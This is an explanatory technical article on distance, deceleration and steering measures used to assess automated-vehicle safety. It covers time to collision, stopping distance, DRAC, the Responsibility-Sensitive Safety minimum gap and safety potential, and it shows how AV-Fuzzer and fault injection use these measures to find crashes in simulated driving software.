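# Distance, deceleration and steering measures of automated-vehicle safety

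## What the measures are and the terms they use

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. Many of the measures engineers use to test how safely an ADS drives are times, especially the seconds left before a collision. Four other measures are the distance a car needs to stop, the deceleration it needs to avoid a crash, its position in the lane, and how often its steering changes direction. Researchers calculate all of them from movement on a real road or in a simulator. The car under assessment is the ego vehicle, and the car directly ahead of it in its lane is the lead vehicle.

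### Why testers cannot wait for crashes

Crashes per mile are the most direct evidence of safety, but serious crashes are so rare that collecting enough data takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long in *Driving to Safety*. If a fleet's chance of driving one mile without a death is R, its chance of driving n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. Testers can claim R with confidence C once 1 − Rⁿ = C, so they need n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death. For the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

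Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate implies about three such crashes in total, which is enough to compare the fleet with human drivers but far too few for an engineer to identify which manoeuvres are dangerous. Milder crashes are more common but still rare. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites an independent study's figure of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

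Crash counts also become available only after the vehicles have been driving. Waymo uses its own counts for retrospective validation and other methods to decide whether a new software release is ready for the road. Mileage targets for testing before release can require impractically long distances, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), if road-test targets for higher automation were derived the way the industry derives them for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, nobody could feasibly meet them.

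### Surrogate measures and test oracles

A surrogate safety measure is a number computed from road users' movements that lets researchers judge crash risk without waiting for crashes. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* bases this on the idea that encounters between road users form a continuum of severity, from frequent mild encounters through less frequent near misses to rare crashes. If researchers knew how frequency falls as severity rises, they could estimate the number of crashes from the number of near misses.

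The approach predates automated vehicles. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, trace its popularity to work at General Motors in 1968 and its foundations to the 1970s. They say people who work on automated vehicles usually call these measures criticality metrics. The vocabulary has not settled. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) finds that researchers in perception, safety measurement and vehicle control use largely separate terms.

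Software testers use these measures for a different purpose. A simulator can run thousands of driving scenarios, and testers need a rule, called a test oracle, to decide which runs pass. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, found that testers of a complete ADS usually base their oracles on safety metrics. A tester picks a measure, sets a threshold, and fails every run that crosses it. Some testers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, so that a program can check it automatically.

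Even collisions need a rule for deciding which ones count as failures, because another car can cut in so late that no driver could have avoided it. Such a crash is not evidence against the automated driving system (ADS). Tang and colleagues describe a method by Han and colleagues, who compare slightly different versions of the same scenario. If the ADS crashes in one version and behaves quite differently in a nearly identical one, they count the crash as avoidable and therefore as a real failure.

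Measures also guide search-based testing in simulation, where a program repeatedly alters a scenario, such as by changing another car's speed or the curve of the road, and uses a safety measure to find more dangerous versions. A poor measure mislabels individual runs and also leads the search away from the scenarios that matter.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two vehicles collide if neither changes speed or course. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 40 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so TTC is 4 seconds. In the Canadian traffic conflict technique, a method from the 1980s, roadside observers grade encounters by whether the lowest TTC falls below 2, 1.6 or 1 second.

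If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second with only 5 metres between them, the gap is not closing and TTC is infinite, even though the ego vehicle would have almost no room if the lead vehicle braked hard. Westhofen and colleagues point out that TTC is also infinite in many scenes at intersections, because a simple prediction seldom puts two vehicles at the same point at the same instant, even if their paths cross. They consider TTC well suited to car following but advise against relying on it alone at urban intersections.

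Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment*, call TTC perhaps the most commonly used safety metric, and it has more evidence behind it than most. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* found five attempts to validate TTC-based indicators against crash records, all reporting a strong correlation. It found none for deceleration-based indicators, but that gap is known only for on-site observation studies, because the review left out simulation and instrumented-car studies.

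Even TTC's correlation with crashes depends on how researchers aggregate it. Chen and colleagues compared video from six Arizona road cameras with five years of crash reports. TTC averaged over all vehicles had practically no linear correlation with crashes (−0.014), while TTC computed between clusters of cars had a correlation of 0.308. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) calls validity, meaning whether a surrogate tracks crash risk, a central issue for all surrogate measures.

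### Temporal and non-temporal metrics

Tang and colleagues divide the commonly used safety metrics into temporal and non-temporal ones. The temporal metrics are TTC and its extensions, time headway (how long the ego vehicle takes to reach the lead vehicle's position) and time to react (how long remains before the last manoeuvre that could still prevent a collision). The non-temporal metrics are stopping distance, lateral position, deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) and steering reversals.

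Tang and colleagues cite sources from three fields for these four measures. Two of the sources come from software testing. For stopping distance they cite AV-Fuzzer (2020), a program that searches for safety violations in the Apollo driving software, and for lateral position they cite DeepHyperion (2021), a tool that generates tests for deep-learning systems. For DRAC they cite a 1991 traffic-engineering paper in which Almqvist, Hydén and Risser examined speed limiters in cars. For steering reversals they cite McLean and Hoffmann's 1971 analysis of human drivers' control movements. DRAC and the reversal count are older than the automated systems they now help to assess, so thresholds that made sense for human drivers need to be justified again for those systems.

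"Non-temporal" is a loose label, because deceleration has seconds in its unit and a reversal rate is a count per unit of time. The four have in common only that their results are not a number of seconds. Tang and colleagues divide the group into distance, deceleration and steering measures. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* also sorts indicators largely by physical quantity, with two families based on time, one based on deceleration and one for the rest.

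de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, follow a scheme by Cai and colleagues that cuts across these lines. Trajectory-based metrics describe gaps between road users, in metres or in seconds, so TTC sits beside plain following distance. Manoeuvre-based metrics describe how hard it would be to avoid an accident by braking or steering, and the required deceleration belongs there. Further categories cover crash energy, uncertainty and combinations of metrics. Neither lane position nor steering reversals appear among their examples, which mostly concern conflicts with other road users. A car can weave badly on an empty road.

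### Constant braking and the friction limit

Stopping distance and DRAC both rest on a simple model in which the car brakes at a constant rate. A car that starts at speed v and decelerates at a constant a has speed v − at after t seconds and has covered vt − ½at² metres. It stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the braking distance is

d = v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) stops in 5 seconds and 50 metres. At twice the speed it needs 200 metres, because stopping distance increases with the square of speed. Solving the same equation for deceleration gives the constant braking needed to stop the car within a known distance, which is the idea behind DRAC. Real brakes don't reach full force immediately, so the model slightly overestimates braking in the first fraction of a second.

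The tyres set a ceiling on a. The road can push back on a tyre with a force of at most about μ times the load on it, where μ, the friction coefficient, depends on tyre and surface. On a level road the load on all four tyres together is the car's mass times gravity, g, or 9.81 m/s². Dividing the force by the mass leaves

a_max ≈ μg.

The mass cancels, so a heavy car and a light one with the same grip can brake about equally hard. On dry asphalt, where 0.8 is a reasonable figure for μ, the limit is about 7.8 m/s², and the car travelling at 20 m/s needs at least 25 metres to stop. On a slippery wet road, with μ at 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s² and the distance is 51 metres. On ice, with μ at 0.1, the car needs just over 200 metres.

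Braking and steering use the same tire grip. If a is the braking deceleration and b the sideways acceleration in a turn, √(a² + b²) cannot exceed roughly μg. A car on dry asphalt that swerves at 5 m/s² therefore has about 6 m/s² left for braking. Some surrogate measures account for this limit. The crash potential index, which de Gelder and colleagues list under uncertainty, estimates the chance of a crash from how often the required deceleration exceeds the maximum available.

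### Closeness, required action and actual behaviour

A tester may want to know three things about an incident: how close the danger is, how strong an evasive action it calls for, and what the vehicle actually did. Much of this distinction comes from the review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*. It adopts a causal model by Davis and colleagues, in which the outcome of an encounter depends on its initial conditions and on the evasive action that follows. Closeness describes the initial conditions. For evasive action, the review lists both the smallest deceleration that would avoid the collision and the deceleration the driver actually used, which can differ greatly.

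The car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, with a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. TTC is 2.5 seconds and the required braking is 4 m/s². If the car brakes at only 2 m/s² for the first second, it covers 19 metres and slows to 18 metres per second. It then needs to brake at 5.2 m/s² to stop within the remaining 31 metres, which is still possible on dry asphalt. On the slippery road with a limit of 3.9 m/s², braking alone could not have prevented the collision even at the start, although TTC was the same 2.5 seconds.

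A hard stop in a braking log may indicate a near miss or a system that brakes harder than the situation requires. Comparing the actual deceleration with the required deceleration helps testers tell the two apart.

| Measure | Unit | What goes into it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | seconds | gap, closing speed | closeness |
| Stopping distance | metres | ego speed, reaction time, assumed braking rate | closeness, once set against the free distance ahead |
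| DRAC | m/s² | gap, speeds of both vehicles | required action |
| Lateral position | metres | vehicle centre, lane centre | actual behaviour, and closeness to the lane edge |
| Steering reversal rate | reversals per minute | steering angle over time | actual behaviour |

None of these five measures covers how badly people would be hurt in a collision. A TTC of 2 seconds may precede a bump in a car park or a fatal collision on a motorway. The review treats injury risk and collision risk as separate parts of severity, and finds no existing indicator that captures every aspect. De Gelder and colleagues caution that criticality metrics do not by themselves establish that an ADS is safe, though they help to find and rank the scenarios worth testing.

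## Stopping distance

Between the moment a hazard appears and the moment the brakes act, a car carries on at its original speed. If that delay, the reaction time, lasts t seconds at speed v, the car covers vt metres before it begins to slow. Adding the braking distance at a constant deceleration a gives the stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / (2a).

The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that brakes at the friction limit, about 7.8 m/s² on a dry road and 3.9 m/s² on a slippery wet one.

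| Road | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 39.8 m | 52.3 m |
| Dry | 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 39.8 m | 77.3 m |
| Wet | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 79.6 m | 92.1 m |
| Wet | 1.5 s | 37.5 m | 79.6 m | 117.1 m |

At 90 km/h, an extra second of reaction time adds 25 metres on either surface, and the wet road adds 40 metres at either reaction time. The distance travelled before braking grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square, so reaction time accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance at lower speeds. The two distances are equal when v = 2at, where v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the reaction time. On the dry road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels farther while reacting than while braking at any speed below 85 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5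 seconds, this is true only below 28 km/h.

### Reaction time without a driver

An ADS also takes time to start slowing the car. A sensor has to register the hazard, software has to recognise it and choose a response, and the brakes have to build up force.

According to Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*), who worked with two automated-driving systems, one from NVIDIA and Baidu's Apollo, production systems recompute their decisions 60 to 100 times a second. Each cycle therefore lasts at most 17 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels less than half a metre. Sensors can be much slower. The slowest in their set-up delivered 7.5 readings a second, so an object that appeared just after a reading would go unseen for 0.13 seconds, while the car travelled 3.3 metres. If the software needs three readings to confirm an object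 and estimate its speed, the delay can reach 0.4 seconds, or 10 metres of travel.

Both systems also filter sensor data and smooth the commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. Jha and colleagues say this absorbs many momentary computing errors. Such filtering can also delay the response to a real change.

Brakes also take time to reach full deceleration. If deceleration rises steadily to its full value over a short period, the stopping distance is about the same as if the car had continued at its initial speed for half that period and then braked fully. A build-up of 0.4 seconds therefore adds about 5 metres at 25 metres per second.

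An ADS can lose much more time by misinterpreting a scene than it loses to these delays. Jha and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a car on Tesla's Autopilot was following another vehicle. When that vehicle changed lanes, Autopilot accelerated towards a second vehicle that it had not registered. Faster computing cycles would not have helped much. To get a realistic t, a tester has to measure from when the hazard becomes visible to when the brakes act, including any time the software spends misinterpreting the scene.

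### Comparing stopping distance with the room available

Stopping distance indicates danger only when compared with the free distance ahead. A vehicle that needs 77 metres to stop poses no danger on an empty road, but it cannot stop in time if a stationary lorry is 50 metres ahead. Formulas for making this comparison differ mainly in their assumptions about what the lead vehicle will do.

The proportion of stopping distance, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 1978, is the distance left to the possible collision point divided by the ego vehicle's shortest braking distance. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of such measures, gives 1 as the point of no return and lists 1.5 as a threshold for classifying scenarios. The original ratio leaves out reaction time. For a vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second on a dry road, 60 metres from a stalled lorry, the shortest braking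 distance is 39.8 metres and the ratio is 1.5. In 2015, Kuang and colleagues added the distance travelled during the reaction time to the denominator, which lowers the ratio to 1.15 for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and to 0.78 for 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore cannot stop before hitting the lorry.

*A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) argues that nobody can obtain a particular driver's reaction time during an assessment. This objection is weaker for an ADS, because a tester can measure its delays. The paper also classifies ten measures by how they assume each vehicle will behave over the next few seconds. Both versions of the proportion of stopping distance assume that the lead vehicle is standing still, whatever its actual speed, so they suit a stalled lorry but not moving traffic.

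The difference of space and stopping distance (DSS) gives the lead vehicle credit for the distance it will cover while braking. With a gap s and a lead vehicle travelling at v_L,

DSS = s + v_L² / (2a) − (vt + v² / (2a)).

A positive result is the number of metres left between the cars once both have stopped. DSS derives a from the road's friction. The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD), which Uno and colleagues introduced in 2002, has the same form but uses a fixed emergency braking rate. When both cars travel at the same speed, the braking terms cancel and leave s − vt. The stopping distance index of Oh and colleagues (2006) allows a different braking rate for each type of vehicle and has only two values, "safe" and "unsafe".

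### The minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned the comparison into a driving rule. Working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that an ADS never causes a crash. The minimum gap behind a lead vehicle is

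s_min = vρ + ½a₁ρ² + (v + a₁ρ)² / (2a₂) − v_L² / (2a₃),

or zero if the result is negative. The response time is ρ. The formula allows for the ego vehicle accelerating at up to a₁ during that time and then braking at no less than a₂, while the lead vehicle brakes at no more than a₃. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

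The first step of the proof shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when both vehicles have stopped. The lead vehicle brakes harder than the ego vehicle, so once their speeds are equal, the lead vehicle is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both stop. The formula keeps the gap above zero at both points. The second step is an induction over the whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the ego vehicle has ρ seconds to start braking at a₂ or more, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each episode ends without a collision, so the next one starts from a safe state.

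If the ego vehicle can brake harder than the lead vehicle, the first step fails. Suppose both travel at 25 metres per second, the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 seconds at 9 m/s². The ego vehicle has the shorter total stopping distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the cars come 1.4 metres closer before the ego vehicle's stronger braking takes effect, so they collide if the initial gap is 1 metre. DSS and the other measures that compare only final positions can miss collisions for the same reason.

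For cars driving towards each other in one lane, RSS adds the two stopping distances and assumes that the car on the wrong side brakes harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the same-direction and opposite-direction rules as separate cases.

The parameters determine how cautious the rule is. Assuming that the lead vehicle could stop instantly would increase the gap in the example to 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they argue that regulators should set the parameter values.

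The next table gives the results of the formulas for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart on a dry road, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The RSS row uses the values above.

| Measure | Assumed behaviour of the lead vehicle | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of stopping distance | stands still | 0.75 | past the point of no return |
| The same, with reaction time | stands still | 0.57 | past the point of no return |
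| DSS and PICUD | brakes as hard as the ego vehicle | +17.5 m | room to spare |
| RSS minimum gap | brakes at up to twice the ego vehicle's rate | 58 m needed | 28 m too close |

Rules for human drivers fall between these assessments. The ego vehicle in the example would reach the lead vehicle's position in 1.2 seconds. According to Westhofen, Germany recommends a gap of 1.8 seconds and fines drivers for gaps below 0.9 seconds. A tester who uses the proportion of stopping distance as a pass-or-fail rule in motorway traffic would fail much legal driving.

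### Safety potential

Jha and colleagues subtract stopping distance from free distance and call the result the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

The safety potential, δ, is the free distance, d_safe, minus the stopping distance, d_stop. The free distance is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting any fixed or moving object. The stopping distance is how far it travels while braking at the highest comfortable rate, which is well below the friction limit. It excludes reaction time. The vehicle counts as safe when δ is positive both along its direction of travel and sideways. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, a separate collision-avoidance framework, also has a "safety potential". Westhofen's example of it compares the times at which two vehicles would stop with the time at which their paths would meet.

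Jha and colleagues used the safety potential, δ, to choose when to inject faults into an ADS. In one simulation at 33.5 metres per second, another car's lane change cut the ego vehicle's δ from 20 metres to 2. When they then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, δ became negative and the car crashed. Their program searched 98,400 possible faults for ones that would turn a positive δ negative. It selected 561 in under four hours, and 460 of those caused hazards when injected. They found no hazards in 5,000 random injections over several weeks.

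### AV-Fuzzer

*AV-FUZZER* uses the same quantity to look for design flaws in software that is working as its developers intended. Li, Li and colleagues left Apollo unchanged and varied only the behaviour of the cars around it, which could follow their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target speed between 0 and 41 metres per second.

The program searches with a genetic algorithm, a method that improves a set of candidates by recombining and altering them over many generations. Each candidate is a driving scenario, made up of a sequence of manoeuvres for every surrounding car. The search goes through these steps:

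1. The program creates random scenarios in which every vehicle starts with a positive safety potential.
2. It runs each scenario in the LGSVL simulator with Apollo driving the ego vehicle, computes δ four times a second, and scores the scenario by the lowest value.
3. It favours scenarios with a low δ for the next generation. It swaps cars between pairs of scenarios with a probability of 0.4 and changes a randomly chosen manoeuvre with a probability of 0.3.
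4. When a scenario comes close to a crash, the program pauses the main search and tries many small variations of that scenario, at twice the usual rate of change.
5. If the scores stop improving on the average of the last five generations, it generates 1,000 new scenarios and restarts from those least like anything it has already tried.

Li and colleagues count a violation only when Apollo crashes after failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or to yield to a vehicle with the right of way. They use safety potential to guide the search, so a negative δ does not count as a violation in itself.

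The AV-Fuzzer paper compares its method with random changes to the traffic and with adaptive stress testing, an existing method that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each method ran for 10 hours on a simulated motorway and 10 hours on a simulated city road.

| Method | Motorway, 10 hours | City road, 10 hours | Total | Types found in 200 hours |
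|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Random changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AV-Fuzzer's 13 critical scenarios already contained all five types of violation. Another 180 hours of searching produced 46 more crashes, all of them variants of the same five:

- A car overtakes Apollo, cuts in and slows down. Apollo does not anticipate the move and hits it from behind. Pony.ai, another developer of automated vehicles, reported a similar crash in Fremont, California.
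- Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars, keeps to the plan after they speed up, and drives between two lanes until it hits one of them.
- A slow car drifts into Apollo's lane. In one run Apollo estimated its speed as zero when it was 4.56 metres per second. In another it predicted the path correctly and tried to overtake across it.
- The car ahead of Apollo crashes into a stationary vehicle and stops almost at once.
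- Apollo perceives two cars side by side as a single car in the next lane and keeps accelerating.

In the pile-up, Apollo began to brake at 41 km/h with 7.3 metres free ahead, but it needed at least 8.75 metres to stop. At that speed, a car travels the missing 1.45 metres in 0.13 seconds, the interval between readings from a sensor that takes 7.5 per second. At the braking rate these figures imply, about 7.4 m/s², Apollo would have hit the other car at roughly 17 km/h. Li and colleagues suggest that it could have steered into the next lane if that was free, an option that a stopping-distance calculation leaves out.

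The experiment is good evidence for AV-Fuzzer as a whole but weaker evidence for safety potential as a measure. The two rival methods differed from AV-Fuzzer in both their search algorithm and what guided the search, and neither had its local search or restarts. Running the same genetic search once with δ and once with TTC would isolate the measure's contribution. The counts are also small and come from one version of Apollo (3.5) in one simulator.

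### What a lateral stopping distance means

A car cannot brake sideways, so the lateral part of safety potential needs its own definition. Jha and colleagues model an emergency stop in which the car brakes at a constant rate and the steering angle stays fixed. They calculate the car's path numerically from its speed, heading, steering angle and wheelbase. The lateral stopping distance is how far sideways the car has moved when it stops. They compare this with the distance to the nearest object on that side, counting the lane's edges as objects.

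For a car driving straight along its lane, the lateral stopping distance is zero. If the car points 2 degrees to one side at 25 metres per second with its wheels straight, and brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 78 metres and ends up 2.7 metres to the side. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so its lateral safety potential is −1.9 metres. Two degrees is also a normal angle for changing lanes at that speed, so if lane edges count as obstacles, the measure will flag an intended lane change just as it flags a drift.

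RSS uses a different rule for sideways distance. It assumes that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other during the response time, then slow their sideways movement to zero while still travelling forwards. The cars are far enough apart if a fixed margin would remain between them. If one car drifts towards the other at 0.5 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and both cars can gain sideways speed at 0.5 m/s² and lose it at 1 m/s², they need about 0.7 metres plus the margin. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, whereas a negative safety potential in either direction makes the vehicle unsafe.

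### Three hard cases

Measures based on stopping distance detect the danger of following a car closely at the same speed, which TTC does not detect. For two cars 5 metres apart, both travelling at 25 metres per second, TTC is infinite, but DSS is −7.5 metres with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and −32.5 metres with 1.5 seconds.

Stopping-distance measures can still be too optimistic if the lead vehicle stops faster than its brakes allow, as in Apollo's pile-up. With a 30-metre gap and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, DSS gives a margin of 17.5 metres. But if the lead vehicle hits a wall and stops dead, the ego vehicle hits that vehicle at about 67 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when the lead vehicle brakes harder than the formula assumes.

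A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the car needs 19 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it hits the pedestrian before it starts braking. A moment earlier, the safety potential could have been large and positive because the sensors had found no object ahead.

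One remedy is to count only the road the sensors can see as free, as if a person might be standing just beyond it. The stopping-distance formula then gives a speed limit for a visible distance D:

v_max = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t).

On a dry road, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the highest speed from which a car can stop within 15 metres (v_max) is 43 km/h. One of the five basic rules of RSS is to be cautious where visibility is limited. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a similar limit to keep tests fair. They start each car slowly enough to stop before the junction, so that an excessive starting speed cannot cause a traffic violation. They propose estimating the limit by repeatedly testing the car's braking in the simulator.

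An ADS travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds detects a stationary queue 70 metres ahead, but cannot determine whether the road is dry or slippery. On a dry road it would stop with 18 metres to spare, but on a slippery road it would need 22 metres more than it has. A 5% downhill slope would add another 11 metres to the stopping distance on the slippery road. To stop in time on a level slippery road, the ADS would have to slow to 78 km/h before it could determine whether the road was slippery.

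When the lead vehicle is moving at the same speed on the same surface, friction cancels out of DSS, so uncertainty about friction matters most for stationary obstacles. Jha and colleagues leave tyres, road conditions and weather out of their model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet or icy roads, but the car still has to select the right ones. Westhofen cites work by Koopman and colleagues showing that RSS misses some cases involving slopes, changing surfaces and uncertain perception.

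### From shorter reaction times to fewer injuries

In *A Statistics and Reaction Time based Framework for Impact Prediction*, Hula, de Zwart and colleagues (2022) use stopping distance to estimate how many injuries to pedestrians and cyclists automated cars might prevent. They first find the speed at which a human driver would need the same stopping distance as the automated car. They then apply the power model, a statistical model in which the number of injury crashes changes with the square of traffic speed.

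In the model, a human driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The first generation of automated cars reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s², and the second generation reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s². At 50 km/h, a first-generation car stops in 27.7 metres, the distance a human driver needs at 39 km/h. The ratio of the two speeds is 0.77 and its square is 0.60, so the model predicts 40% fewer injury crashes. A second-generation car stops in the distance a human driver needs at 28 km/h, so the predicted reduction is 69%. Without the stronger braking, the second generation's shorter reaction time would reduce injury crashes by about 44%.

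Hula and colleagues apply this reduction only to the 30% of crashes in which they assume the pedestrian or cyclist is at fault. They assume that automated cars would eliminate the other 70%. If every car were automated, by these formulas 18% of today's injury crashes would remain with the first generation at 50 km/h and 9% with the second. Most of the predicted benefit therefore comes from the assumption about fault, and braking contributes 12 or 21 percentage points.

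The assumption that equal stopping distances mean equal safety is also doubtful. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the second-generation car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres before it brakes, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed. The human driver, whose car has the same stopping distance at 28 km/h, also fails to brake in time but hits the pedestrian at that lower speed. The method therefore overstates the benefit when a person appears at close range. Braking at 9 m/s² also requires a friction coefficient of about 0.92, which is more than many dry roads provide. Hula and colleagues add that the causes of past crashes are uncertain and that the method omits new risks such as system failures and cyberattacks.

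## Deceleration needed to avoid a crash

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the braking rate the ego vehicle needs to avoid a crash in the road available, unlike stopping-distance measures, which assume a braking rate and calculate the length of road needed. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, credit DRAC to Cooper and Ferguson, who studied conflicts at T-junctions in 1976. Tang and colleagues instead cite a paper on speed limiters published 15 years later.

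### Closing speed and required braking

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a lead vehicle that holds a lower speed v_L, and the gap between them is s. Relative to the lead vehicle, the ego vehicle approaches at the closing speed Δv = v − v_L. To avoid a collision it has to lose that speed within s metres. The braking-distance formula then reads s = Δv² / (2a), and solving it for the deceleration a gives

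DRAC = Δv² / (2s).

Since TTC equals s / Δv, an equivalent form is

DRAC = Δv / (2 × TTC).

Two encounters with the same TTC can need different amounts of braking. A car closing at 10 metres per second from 20 metres away has a TTC of 2 seconds and a DRAC of 2.5 m/s². A car closing at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but its DRAC is 5 m/s². On a slippery road where the tyres allow 3.9 m/s², only the first car can avoid a crash by braking.

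A car that brakes at exactly its DRAC matches the lead vehicle's speed just as the bumpers touch. This takes twice the TTC, or 4 seconds in both examples. DRAC stays constant while the car brakes at that rate, falls if it brakes harder and rises if it brakes more gently. If the car does not brake, DRAC climbs faster and faster as the gap shrinks. On a dry road where braking is limited to 7.8 m/s², the car closing at 10 metres per second has 1.4 seconds before braking alone can no longer prevent a crash, and the car closing at 20 metres per second has 0.7 seconds.

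### A missing factor of 2

Published versions of the formula differ. *A Novel Surrogate Safety Indicator Based on Constant Initial Acceleration* (Fazekas, Hennecke and colleagues, 2017) and *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) divide the squared closing speed by twice the gap. Lu and colleagues, *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) divide it by the gap alone. Leaving out the 2 doubles the result, which then exceeds the minimum braking needed. A car braking at the doubled rate would match the lead vehicle's speed with half the gap remaining.

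The difference matters most when researchers compare DRAC with a threshold. The electric-vehicle study counts how often DRAC exceeds limits between 2 and 5 m/s², but with its version of the formula, a car crosses those limits when it needs to brake at only 1 to 2.5 m/s². The error probably matters less in the spiking-threshold paper, which uses DRAC as an input to a neural network, because training can compensate for a constant factor.

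### Equal speeds

DRAC is zero whenever the ego vehicle is no faster than the lead vehicle, however small the gap. TTC has the same blind spot.

The blind spot covers a large part of ordinary traffic. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, analysed aerial recordings of 1,041 vehicles on an expressway in Nanjing. DRAC was zero for this reason in 51.2% of the 745,540 moments in which one vehicle followed another. Laughter proposes calculating what would happen if the lead vehicle braked immediately. In the main version, the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², while the following vehicle keeps its current acceleration for 1 second and then also brakes at 6 m/s². The score is the share of the current gap that would disappear.

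Among the moments with no closing speed, 98.8% scored above zero and 7.6% led to a collision in the calculation. A score above zero is little evidence of danger, because the score is positive if the gap would shrink at all. The 7.6% figure depends on the assumed braking rates and reaction time, and it can't be checked against the recordings because they contain no crashes.

When both vehicles travel at the same steady speed, Laughter's calculation gives the same final gap as PICUD, the stopping-distance measure that assumes both vehicles brake hard. Laughter's calculation adds the following vehicle's acceleration. At 25 metres per second, a following car needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid a crash under the assumed braking, or 29.8 metres if it is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the lead vehicle brakes. In a separate simulation by Laughter, with the gap and the lead vehicle's braking held fixed,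 collisions became more frequent as this acceleration rose.

### A lead vehicle that brakes

If the lead vehicle is already slowing at a_L, the ego vehicle has to match that deceleration and also lose the closing speed:

a_req = a_L + Δv² / (2s).

For the car closing at 10 metres per second from 20 metres, a lead vehicle braking at 3 m/s² raises the required deceleration from 2.5 to 5.5 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues call this quantity the required longitudinal acceleration and treat DRAC as another name for it, although most authors reserve DRAC for a lead vehicle at constant speed. The formula in their review and in the catalogue entry *Required Longitudinal Acceleration* counts braking as negative but wrongly adds the closing-speed term instead of subtracting it. In this example, that would give 0.5 m/s² of braking instead of 5.5.

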